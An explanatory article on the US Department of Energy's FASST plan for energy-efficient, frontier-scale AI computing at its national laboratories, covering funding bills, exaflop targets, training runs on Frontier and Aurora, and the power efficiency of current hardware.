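# Frontier-scale, energy-efficient AI computing at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories

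## What the FASST computing pillar asked for

In 2024, the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed giving its national laboratories computers that could train and run the largest AI models using no more electricity than the laboratories could obtain and pay for. This was one of four pillars of an initiative called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Congress never passed the bill that would have set up FASST, but DOE has kept pursuing much of what the computing pillar described.

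DOE owns 17 national laboratories, where more than 40,000 scientists and engineers work. Their computing goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Senator Joe Manchin recalled at a September 2024 hearing that the project already relied on computational modelling (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now relies on simulation to maintain the nuclear stockpile. DOE's Office of Science runs other machines for open research and grants time on them to universities and companies.

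As a result, DOE has computers that no other public body in the country matches. When it issued its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024), it owned the world's two fastest public supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne near Chicago. A third, El Capitan, was due at Lawrence Livermore in California later that year. Tourassi of Oak Ridge told the House science committee that the laboratory's last four machines had each ranked first in the world, and that over a decade its computing power had grown 500-fold while its energy use had grown only fourfold.

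### Exaflops and AI exaflops

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second, and an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second. Today's supercomputers do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of similar operations at once.

AI puts two different loads on such a machine: training and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the model predicts its data well. A large training run is a single job that occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions, and consists of many small jobs that can run in many places.

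Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Physics simulations mostly use 64 bits (FP64), which hold about 16 decimal digits, because small rounding errors can accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with much less precision. BF16, a common 16-bit format, holds only two or three decimal digits. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and the circuits that multiply them are far smaller, so many more fit on the same chip. SiliconANGLE (2025), reporting on a later DOE machine, described this as trading some accuracy for faster processing.

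The TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, measures how fast each machine solves a huge set of linear equations at 64-bit precision (FP64). An "AI exaflop" counts operations at 16 bits or fewer, and usually refers to the hardware's theoretical peak rather than a measured speed. Frontier entered the ranking in 2022 at about 1.1 exaflops. Two years later, a DOE planner equated 200 AI exaflops with ten times the AI speed of "current Exascale", which puts the existing hardware at roughly 20 AI exaflops. That figure is so much higher than Frontier's score because the unit is different. Comparing a DOE target in AI exaflops with a TOP500 score therefore requires converting one into the other first.

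### The four pillars

DOE announced FASST in May 2024 and published a roadmap on 16 July (*DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science*, 2024). The accompanying fact sheet, which Utility Dive summarised, divided the work into four areas. Under AI-ready data, DOE would turn its classified and unclassified scientific data into collections for itself and its partners to train and test models on. Frontier-Scale AI Computing Infrastructure and Platforms covered the computers. Under Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems, DOE would use the data and computers to build large scientific models and study how such models behave. AI Applications covered applying the models to problems such as batteries, cancer drugs and national security.

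*DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), which that office showed to another advisory committee that September, gives a version of the computing pillar in which DOE would build "the next generation of energy efficient AI-enabled supercomputing platforms and algorithms", together with fast data networks and storage. DOE would also set up public-private partnerships, including agreements with vendors to develop new technology. The pillar included no target speed, power limit or date. Its emphasis on efficiency reflected concern about AI's growing demand for energy, which Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm had already called a "problem", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

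Private companies were already building bigger machines, but DOE argued that it should build its own, mainly because companies would not do the science. AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) quotes Rick Stevens, who heads the computing directorate at Argonne and helped to design FASST, as saying of the private sector that "they're interested in it; they can't afford to do it". Manchin similarly argued at the Senate hearing that fields such as nuclear security and genomics had problems with no established commercial market. DOE also holds classified data that it cannot simply hand to an outside firm.

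A further reason is that governments wanting to regulate AI need people who understand it and do not work for the companies being regulated. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens proposed DOE as a "trusted neutral party" to supply them. Some of this work was already under way without new machines. Helena Fu, who directed the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told the senators that the NNSA had for some time been evaluating open and proprietary models for security risks. Testing a finished model requires inference, which takes far less computing than training. The case for public training machines therefore depends on the stronger claim that staff who build large models learn things about them that outside testers miss. That seems plausible, but it is harder to show than the need for testers. DOE's neutrality would also be limited, because the computing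 pillar depended on agreements with the industry.

### Stevens's targets

Stevens gave the numbers missing from the pillar in a talk on 29 May 2024 to the experts who advise DOE on scientific computing. The talk was scheduled for 45 minutes at the end of the day, according to the agenda, the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee* (2024).

Stevens wanted DOE to train about ten frontier-scale models a year, each for a field such as materials, biology or nuclear security. AIP reported his estimate that this work could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale machines. He therefore asked for separate training systems at a few sites, with a total of 200 AI exaflops. For inference, he asked for another 200 AI exaflops, in thousands of servers spread over about ten sites. He expected about 200,000 researchers to use the finished models every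 day.

His slides allow a rough check on the training figure. They list 10 exaflops running for 100 days alongside 10^26 operations, the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs to the government. The two figures roughly match, since 10^19 operations a second for 8.64 million seconds comes to about 0.9 × 10^26. Ten runs of 10^26 operations in a year would need about 32 exaflops around the clock, and the requested peak of 200 exaflops is about six times that. Real training runs achieve well under half of a machine's peak, and teams also need time for trial runs and failures, so the request looks generous but not extravagant for models of that size. It would have been tight for models several times larger.

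Stevens also sketched a timetable by US fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the year before.

| Fiscal year | AI exaflops deployed | Scientific foundation models | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 100 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 200 | 8 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 500 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 12 | 20,000 |

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. It is unclear whether each year's exaflops include those of previous years. If they do, the plan would pass the combined 400 exaflops for training and inference in fiscal 2029. The 20,000 users at the end of the table are a tenth of the daily users Stevens hoped to have eventually.

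The most demanding target was for energy efficiency. Stevens wanted investment to push towards 1,000 exaflops at 100 megawatts, or ten trillion operations per joule. He didn't specify the numerical precision for this or any of the other targets. On recent AI chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed. A machine with 1,000 AI exaflops at 4 bits might therefore have only about 250 at 16 bits, so it could meet the target or badly miss it depending on the format chosen.

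None of this was adopted policy. Stevens called it a "sketch of a plan", AIP reported, and did not estimate its cost. DOE's July announcement included none of the figures, and in September DOE officials still described FASST as a proposed initiative. The targets are best read as one well-placed planner's view of what "frontier-scale" would require. They are still useful because the official pillar contains no benchmarks.

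### The money and the bill

The funding figure for FASST came from a bill that Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski introduced on 10 July 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. Stevens (2024) gave the total as "$12B over five years" in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, a later version of his talk. By comparison, DOE had requested $455 million for all its AI projects in fiscal 2025. The bill would only have authorised the funding, and Congress would still have had to provide the money in separate spending bills.

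*FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a copy of the FASST slides that a Brookhaven laboratory department head presented in January 2025, gives four labels (data, compute, models and applications) and four yearly sums ($700 million, $1 billion, $500 million and $200 million). The sums add up to the bill's $2.4 billion. If they follow the order of the labels, as seems likely, computing would have received $1 billion a year, the largest share. This was again a planning figure, since the senators had not divided the money among the pillars. It was already in doubt by the time of Hoisie's talk, since a later slide repeats the four labels with question marks in place of the sums.

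The bill gave the computing pillar more definite duties than the fact sheet had. DOE would have had to:

- build testbeds, small installations for trying out new hardware and software;
- develop and deploy energy-efficient AI hardware and software for frontier systems;
- provide both classified and unclassified machines;
- buy the computing needed to train, evaluate and run foundation models, from suppliers it had screened.

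Manchin and Murkowski counted any model with more than a trillion parameters as frontier AI, so they had large general systems in mind as well as small specialised ones.

The Senate energy committee advanced the bill on 19 November 2024, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The committee's replacement text, the U.S. Senate's amended *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), kept FASST and almost all of its computing duties but removed the $2.4 billion a year and named no other sum for the programme. A House bill introduced in September 2024 proposed $300 million a year, an eighth of the Senate bill's original figure, according to the summary in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The timeline in Congress Docket's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* shows that the House bill cleared its committee by voice vote on 25 September and then stalled. Neither bill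 became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The questions DOE put to the public

While Congress considered the bills, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked outsiders how it should carry out FASST. It published a request for information (RFI) on 12 September 2024, inviting AI developers, data-centre companies, universities, investors and civil society groups to submit up to 15 pages each by 11 November. Four of the questions dealt with computing.

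Question 2(a) asked how DOE could spend FASST's money to keep several hardware makers in competition and maintain the US lead in AI computing. Competition is a concern because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips. DOE suggested its existing testbeds as one way to help, since a laboratory that tries out a newcomer's chip gives that company an early and demanding customer.

In question 2(b), DOE asked how to make small companies and new research teams aware that they can apply for time on the machines. It also asked how to judge different ways of allocating that time when some users want to train large foundation models. This is difficult for a public facility because one such run can displace hundreds of ordinary projects.

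DOE asked in question 2(c) how it could continue to support energy-efficient AI hardware, algorithms and platforms. It named no target here either. In question 3(b), in the part on models, it raised the possibility of prize competitions for efficient model designs.

In Question 2(d), DOE asked how to support hardware and software for science where scientific needs differ from those of ordinary commercial AI. The clearest example is FP64, which simulations use heavily but most buyers of AI chips have little use for. DOE also asked how to work with other computing providers, whether they install machines at a laboratory or rent them out through the cloud, so that it could choose from a range of hardware.

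None of DOE's four questions asked how large the machines should be, or whether the laboratories should train general frontier models or smaller scientific ones. In a reply titled *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, Lockwood (2024), a former DOE laboratory employee who had moved to the AI infrastructure industry, pressed the department to decide which kind of model to train.

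On 13 December, a month after the deadline, DOE reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025. In the *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), it cited "overwhelming public interest" and several requests for more time. The new deadline fell four weeks after the Biden administration left office. DOE's page for the RFI has no synthesis of the answers. Nor does FASST's old web address, which now hosts a general DOE page, *What is Super Intelligence?*, that does not mention FASST. (Federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" since 2026 as a name for all AI.) FASST still had no funding in November 2024, and the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led AI-for-science programme launched a year later, has since replaced it, as Lockwood notes.

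## Training frontier models on Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

DOE's three exascale machines were built mainly for simulation, but their GPUs can also train AI models. Their peak speeds at 16-bit precision (BF16) are 10 to 30 times their FP64 speeds.

| Machine | Laboratory | First ranked | GPUs | FP64 speed (measured) | BF16 speed (peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 2022 | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | 1.353 exaflops | about 14.5 exaflops |
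| Aurora | Argonne | 2023 | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 1.012 exaflops | about 29 exaflops |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 2024 | about 45,000 AMD MI300A | 1.809 exaflops | about 44 exaflops |

The FP64 speeds come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and Aurora's GPU count comes from *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025). The other two GPU counts are estimates based on each machine's processor core count. Each BF16 peak is the GPU count multiplied by one GPU's rated speed. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Earth-system model trained on Aurora, gives 458 teraflops (trillion FLOP per second) for Aurora's GPU and 383 for the MI250X. AMD rates the MI300A at about 980 teraflops.

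El Capitan ranks second, Frontier third and Aurora fourth on the November 2026 TOP500 list. China's LineShine took first place from El Capitan in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, and the top ten has not changed since (TOP500, 2026). LineShine has no GPUs, which makes it less suited to AI. It came fourth with 7.9 exaflops on a second benchmark, which allows lower precision for most of the work, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan led that benchmark with 16.7 exaflops, followed by Aurora with 11.6 and Frontier with 11.4. Aurora's lead was small even though its BF16 peak is twice Frontier's, so peak speed is a poor predictor of measured performance.

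El Capitan works mainly on the nuclear stockpile, and most published training experiments come from the other two machines.

### Splitting a model across thousands of GPUs

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model, calculate how each parameter should change to improve the predictions (the gradients), and update the parameters.

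Training a large model takes more memory than one GPU has. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) count at least 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a higher-precision copy of the parameter and 8 for running averages used to update it. Each GPU in Frontier and Aurora consists of two halves with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece, and software usually treats the halves as separate GPUs. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, more than one half holds. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 6.5 terabytes, or more than 100 half-GPUs, before counting any intermediate results.

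Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that all copies stay identical. To save memory, the groups can also split the optimizer's running averages among themselves instead of each storing all of them.

Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer of the model across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own piece, and the GPUs combine their results before the next layer can start. These exchanges are so frequent that they need very fast links. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two halves of a Frontier GPU exchange data at 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, but the link between servers carries only 25.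 The paper recommends keeping tensor parallelism inside one server, which has eight half-GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. It splits each batch into micro-batches that pass through the stages one after another. The last GPUs are idle at the start of each batch, and the first are idle at the end. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle time is about (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time.

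For a trillion-parameter model, Dash and colleagues used 8-way tensor parallelism and 64 pipeline stages, so each copy of the model occupied 512 half-GPUs. With 1,600 micro-batches per copy, idle time was about 4% of working time. Keeping idle time that low is hard on the whole machine. Frontier has room for almost 150 such copies, but very large batches can make training unstable, and the largest batch the researchers knew of for an open model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 of their micro-batches. Splitting that batch among the copies would give each about 54 micro-batches, and the GPUs would be idle for longer than they worked. Giving each GPU several smaller stages reduces idle time but adds communication.

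Hardware failures also delay training. One broken server can stop the whole job, so the risk grows with the number of servers. Allen and colleagues found that Aurora's failure rates were in line with those of other large AI training systems. Vooturi and colleagues kept spare servers ready and restarted the job automatically when a server failed. They also alternated between two places when saving the state of the training run, so that a failure during a save would leave the previous copy intact. Some faulty servers kept running but produced invalid numbers that would have spread through the model, so the software checked for these on every half-GPU.

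### Speed tests on Frontier

The main published tests on Frontier measured training speed and stopped long before a model had learned much. Dash and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge, first adapted training software written for Nvidia's GPUs to Frontier's AMD ones. They then ran an automated search for good settings, in trials of up to 20 minutes on at most 16 servers, many of which ran out of memory. With the best settings they reached 38% of peak speed for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36% for 175 billion and 32% for a trillion. The trillion-parameter run lasted ten training steps. Speed per half-GPU held steady up to 3,072 half-GPUs, only about 4% of the machine.

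Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Democratizing AI* with AxoNN, software that divides the matrices more finely instead of using a pipeline. They also ran ten steps per test and increased the model's size along with the number of half-GPUs.

| Half-GPUs | Parameters | Speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 billion | 0.04 exaflops | 41% |
| 8,192 | 80 billion | 0.57 exaflops | 36% |
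| 16,384 | 160 billion | 1.02 exaflops | 32% |
| 32,768 | 320 billion | 1.38 exaflops | 22% |

The last test used a little under half of Frontier. Doubling the number of half-GPUs from 16,384 to 32,768 raised the speed by only about a third, mainly because communication took up a larger share of the time.

Part of the shortfall comes from the AMD chips and their software. Even a single half-GPU multiplying large matrices reached only 65% of its rated speed. One type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of peak until Singh and colleagues programmed AxoNN to time the alternatives and switch to one nearly eight times faster. AxoNN reached 49% of peak on 4,096 older Nvidia GPUs in Perlmutter, another DOE machine, but only 23% on 6,144 newer Nvidia GPUs in the Alps system in Switzerland, so low utilisation also occurs on Nvidia hardware.

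### How long Frontier would need

A common rule gives the computation needed to train a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the GPUs perform one multiplication and one addition per parameter to compute the model's prediction, and about twice as many operations to compute the gradients.

Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. All of Frontier, running at 35% of its 14.5-exaflop peak, would sustain about 5.1 exaflops and finish the same training in about 87 days.

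The 35% is optimistic, since the researchers measured such rates on about a tenth of Frontier or less. At the 22% of peak measured in the largest AxoNN test, the run would take four and a half months. Even that may be too short, because AxoNN's speeds appear to include repeated calculations. To save memory, both teams discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues projected that training an 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 25.5 days with 8,192 half-GPUs. By the rule of six, that is 28% of peak, compared with the 36% they measured. The same correction would lengthen the Llama run to about six months.

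Lockwood estimated in 2024 that Frontier would need at least three to six months to train this model, which fits these figures well. He assumed uninterrupted use of the full machine, so failures and trial runs would add to that time.

Stevens's yardstick of 10 exaflops for 100 days amounts to a run more than twice as large. Frontier would need about 200 days to complete it, even at 35% utilisation. Aurora could finish in 100 days at that utilisation, but Vooturi and colleagues do not state what share of peak their language models reached there. Dash and colleagues give the example of a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, which needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 32% utilisation they measured, training it would take about ten months on all of Frontier, or 20 years on the 3,072 half-GPUs they used.

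### Models trained on trillions of tokens

The models that DOE's machines have trained on trillions of tokens are far smaller. Vooturi and colleagues at Intel trained two on Aurora, each on 4 trillion tokens with 256 of the machine's 10,624 servers. Mula-1B is an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Mula-7B is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, here 1.3 billion of 6.9 billion. Only these active parameters count in the rule of six, so both models needed about the same computation. Mula-7B averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests and Mula-1B 60.3%. OLMoE, a model of the same design as Mula-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 68.5% after about 30% more training on the same data. The similar scores of Mula-7B and OLMoE suggest that Aurora's less widely used Intel GPUs and software train models correctly.

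The team also started training models with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters but stopped each at 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of the data. In a separate speed test, they ran the largest model on up to 12,288 half-GPUs, about a tenth of Aurora. Each half-GPU still worked at about 90% of the speed it reached in a group of 384.

Argonne is developing its own series of models for science, AuroraGPT, in a project led by Stevens. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported early on that the laboratory had begun training a version with a trillion parameters. The project's later talk slides, *AuroraGPT*, describe much smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens and one with 2 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens.

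| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP (rule of six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-220B (stopped early) | 10 billion | 0.1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^22 |
| Mula-7B | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (on Meta's cluster) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3,800 × 10^22 |

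Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 450 times as much computation as training either AuroraGPT model. Mula-220B has the most parameters of the Aurora models in the table but used the least computation, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of a laboratory's progress.

Other teams have used the machines for specialised models. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes using 184 of Frontier's servers to further train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on astronomy. According to its title, the resulting model performs at the level of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, in astronomy. An AI weather model trained on Frontier was a finalist for the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, according to OLCF's *November 2025 Highlights and News* (2025).

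### The largest commercial clusters

Companies have much bigger machines. By early 2025 Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. At the 989 BF16 teraflops that Nvidia advertises for its H100 chip, they would total nearly 200 exaflops. This is 14 times Frontier's peak, more than twice the combined peak of DOE's three exascale machines, and about what Stevens had requested for all of DOE's training. At 35% utilisation, Colossus could repeat the Llama run in about a week. Companies have built larger clusters since, so the gap in 2026 is wider.

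Most of this gap is missing from the TOP500 because owners decide whether to submit their machines. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a large AI company. It is also difficult for outsiders to make exact comparisons. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a plausible machine in its dataset.

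### Whether DOE should train frontier models

Lockwood argues that DOE should not try to catch up. In his view, its experts confuse two kinds of model. They support plans for trillion-parameter models by citing scientific successes with models that have a few billion parameters and take hours to train. He wants DOE to choose between them because, he writes, "the two have little overlap".

He argues against training the large models because one would occupy Frontier for months, displacing every other project on the machine, and a trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as long. He also thinks the result would probably disappoint, because a specialised language model tends to do worse than a larger general one. He suggests distillation instead, in which a company's frontier model generates training data and DOE combines this with its own scientific knowledge to train small models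 on its existing machines.

The separate training machines that Stevens requested would avoid displacing other work. He also argues that scientific models will need more data, and more kinds of data, than language models. His plan set a target of 1,000 trillion tokens from fields such as fusion, climate and particle physics, over 60 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. Little of this is the kind of text that commercial models mostly learn from, so Lockwood's point about specialised language models may not apply. According to Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, Argonne also aims to gain understanding by building a series of increasingly powerful models and learning from each.

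Lockwood's argument is stronger for general language models. Distillation would leave DOE dependent on a company's service, a serious drawback for classified work, but DOE can avoid this by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines, without training a frontier model itself. Singh and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 405B on Frontier, using only 128 half-GPUs, to study how models memorise their training data. They trained Llama models of several sizes further on Wikipedia articles and checked whether the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of each article exactly. After six passes, models with up to 13 billion parameters had memorised under 1% of the articles, while Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 67%. DOE wants to do this kind of independent research on large models, and the study required a public supercomputer but no new frontier model.

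Stevens partly supports this approach in his own slides, where he advises teams building applications to start with open models and replace them as better ones appear. The stronger argument for large training runs at DOE is that it has scientific data no company has used. It is still unknown whether a very large model trained on that data would beat a general model with access to it, and the Mula and AuroraGPT runs were too small to test this.

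## Energy-efficient hardware and the supply of electricity

A laboratory can only run a machine that its site can power and cool. Before El Capitan arrived, Lawrence Livermore spent about $100 million on its main computing building, raising the electrical capacity from 45 to 85 megawatts. The electricity bill is less of an obstacle. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, running Frontier at full load for five years would cost about $75 million, an eighth of the machine's $600 million price. Efficiency matters mainly because it determines how much computing a laboratory can do with a limited power supply.

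Engineers measure the energy efficiency of computing hardware in FLOP per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as FLOP per joule.

### Where the energy goes

Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2014 that multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on the chips of the time, while fetching one 32-bit number from main memory took 640. Both figures have fallen since, but a large gap remains. Chip designers therefore place memory beside the processor and try to reuse each number many times before fetching another.

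Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in AI, allows a lot of data reuse, while many simulations do not. El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) on HPCG, a benchmark that resembles such simulations, according to TOP500 (2026). That is about 1% of its score on the main TOP500 test.

The network, power conversion and other equipment also use energy, so a whole machine is always less efficient than its chips. China's LineShine is a clear example because it has only one kind of processor. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) lists that chip at 60.3 teraflops and 690 watts, or 87 gigaflops (billion FLOP per second) per watt, while the complete machine achieves 52 gigaflops per watt. LineShine's roughly 45,000 processors would draw 31 megawatts at their rated power, but the machine draws 42, which leaves about a quarter of the electricity for everything else. The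 processors also reach only 80% of their peak speed on the test.

Cooling the building takes additional electricity. Operators track this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity used by the whole facility divided by the electricity used by the computers. A PUE of 1.4 means that cooling and other overheads add 40% to the computers' electricity use.

### DOE's machines on the Green500

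The Green500 ranks the TOP500 machines by FP64 speed per watt. The last column below divides each machine's theoretical BF16 peak by the power it drew during the FP64 test, so it is only a rough guide to efficiency in AI work.

| Machine | Power (megawatts) | FP64 gigaflops per watt | BF16 teraflops per watt (peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 24.6 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| Aurora | 38.7 | 26.2 | 0.7 |
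| El Capitan | 29.7 | 60.9 | 1.5 |

Aurora does badly on the FP64 measure partly because it reaches only 51% of its peak speed on the test, compared with about 65% for the other two.

KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, ranked first for energy efficiency in June 2026, with 73.3 gigaflops per watt. It has less than a five-hundredth of El Capitan's speed, and TOP500 (2026) notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as machines grow. ROMEO-2025, which has the same design as KAIROS but is about three times as fast, achieves 70.9 gigaflops per watt. El Capitan's efficiency is therefore good for its size.

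The Green500 record has barely risen in recent years. JEDI, a small German machine, scored 72.7 gigaflops per watt when it took first place for the second time in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024). KAIROS uses the same Nvidia chip. Newer AI chips have not raised the record because their makers have concentrated on low-precision arithmetic, which the Green500 does not measure.

### How close hardware is to the target

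Stevens's goal of 1,000 exaflops at 100 megawatts requires 10 teraflops per watt. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together draw 93 megawatts and have a combined BF16 peak of about 88 exaflops. At BF16 precision, meeting the goal would mean about 11 times their combined peak for roughly the same power.

The next table shows the peak efficiency of recent Nvidia hardware, based on Nvidia's speed ratings without the speedup from skipping zeros. The B200 and Rubin are from the two generations after the H100. Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, according to trade-press reports.

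| Hardware | Power | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | 700 watts | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| B200 GPU | 1,200 watts | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rack of 72 B200 GPUs | about 120 kilowatts | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Rubin GPU (training) | up to 2,300 watts | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |

*Efficiency in teraflops per watt.*

At BF16, the format that Stevens's contemporaries mostly trained in, even the best chip on the market would have to be almost five times as efficient to meet the target. A 1,000-exaflop machine made of B200 racks would need about 670 megawatts before cooling at BF16, and about 170 at FP4. At FP4, a Rubin chip passes the target, and a whole Rubin rack would reach about 11 teraflops per watt if it had the same proportional overhead as a B200 rack. DOE could therefore plausibly buy a machine that met the target at FP4.

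### The energy of one training run

Repeating the training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about three months on all of Frontier, at an optimistic 35% utilisation. At 24.6 megawatts, the run would use about 50 gigawatt-hours, as much electricity as nearly 5,000 American homes use in a year. At the lower utilisation that researchers measured on larger parts of the machine, it could use twice as much electricity.

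A machine that met the target and achieved 40% utilisation would perform 4 trillion useful operations per joule. The same training would take 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^12) = 9.5 × 10^12 joules, or about 2.6 gigawatt-hours. If the machine met the target only at FP4 but had to train at BF16, it would use at least four times as much energy.

Meta's own run falls between these figures. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, or about 22 gigawatt-hours at the chips' full rated power, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Much of Frontier's disadvantage comes from its older GPUs, which AMD introduced in 2021.

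### Lower precision and its cost to simulation

Cutting precision has produced most of the recent efficiency gains. From the H100 to Rubin, BF16 efficiency rose by only about a quarter, while efficiency at the lowest precision available for training rose more than fivefold. Training at lower precision seems to do little harm to model quality. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its large V3 model mostly at FP8 in 2024. A year later, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly at FP4, and it scored almost as well as a version trained at FP8. Further gains of this kind are limited, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1.

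Nvidia increasingly gives chip area to AI instead of to circuits for FP64, the double-precision arithmetic that many scientific simulations use. It rates the H100 at 67 teraflops of FP64, the B200 at 40 and the later B300 at little more than 1. A laboratory that buys the most efficient AI chip may therefore get one that is worse for nuclear or climate modelling.

Lockwood thinks scientists should adapt, and that FASST should begin by asking "what will it take to achieve the desired outcomes using BFLOAT16?" (another name for BF16) instead of treating FP64 as a requirement. Some evidence supports this. A program can do most of its calculations at low precision and then correct the answer in a few more accurate steps, and El Capitan runs about nine times as fast on the TOP500 benchmark that allows this method as on the FP64 one. But that benchmark solves equations that suit the method. Simulations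 that spend most of their energy moving data gain at most fourfold from replacing 64-bit numbers with 16-bit ones, and some cannot tolerate the larger rounding errors.

### Specialised chips, cooling and algorithms

GPUs still carry out a wide range of tasks, and a more specialized chip can waste less energy. Argonne runs a testbed where researchers can try chips from smaller AI companies, including Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. Cerebras makes a single processor the size of a dinner plate, with memory spread across it so that data travels only short distances. In 2024 researchers from Cerebras and three DOE laboratories used this processor to simulate the motion of about 800,000 metal atoms. The processor completed 179 times as many steps per second as Frontier's GPUs could, and used much less energy per step. The researchers chose a problem that fits on one chip and that GPUs handle poorly,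 so the result is little guide to how the processor would perform when training a large language model.

Sandia has tested Hala Point, an Intel machine whose circuits are loosely modelled on neurons and stay idle until a signal arrives. Intel reports more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, which appears to be better than Stevens's target. But the figure is hard to compare with a GPU's because Intel obtained it with networks with most connections absent, which let the chip skip most of the work.

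Better cooling offers a smaller but more certain gain. Frontier's cooling water enters at about 32°C, warm enough for outside air to remove the heat without refrigeration for most of the year. DOE's renewable-energy laboratory in Colorado has reported an average PUE of about 1.04 with a similar approach. Lowering a facility's PUE from 1.4 to 1.04 cuts its total electricity use by about a quarter. Almost no further savings are possible from cooling after that, and DOE's newest machines already use warm-water cooling.

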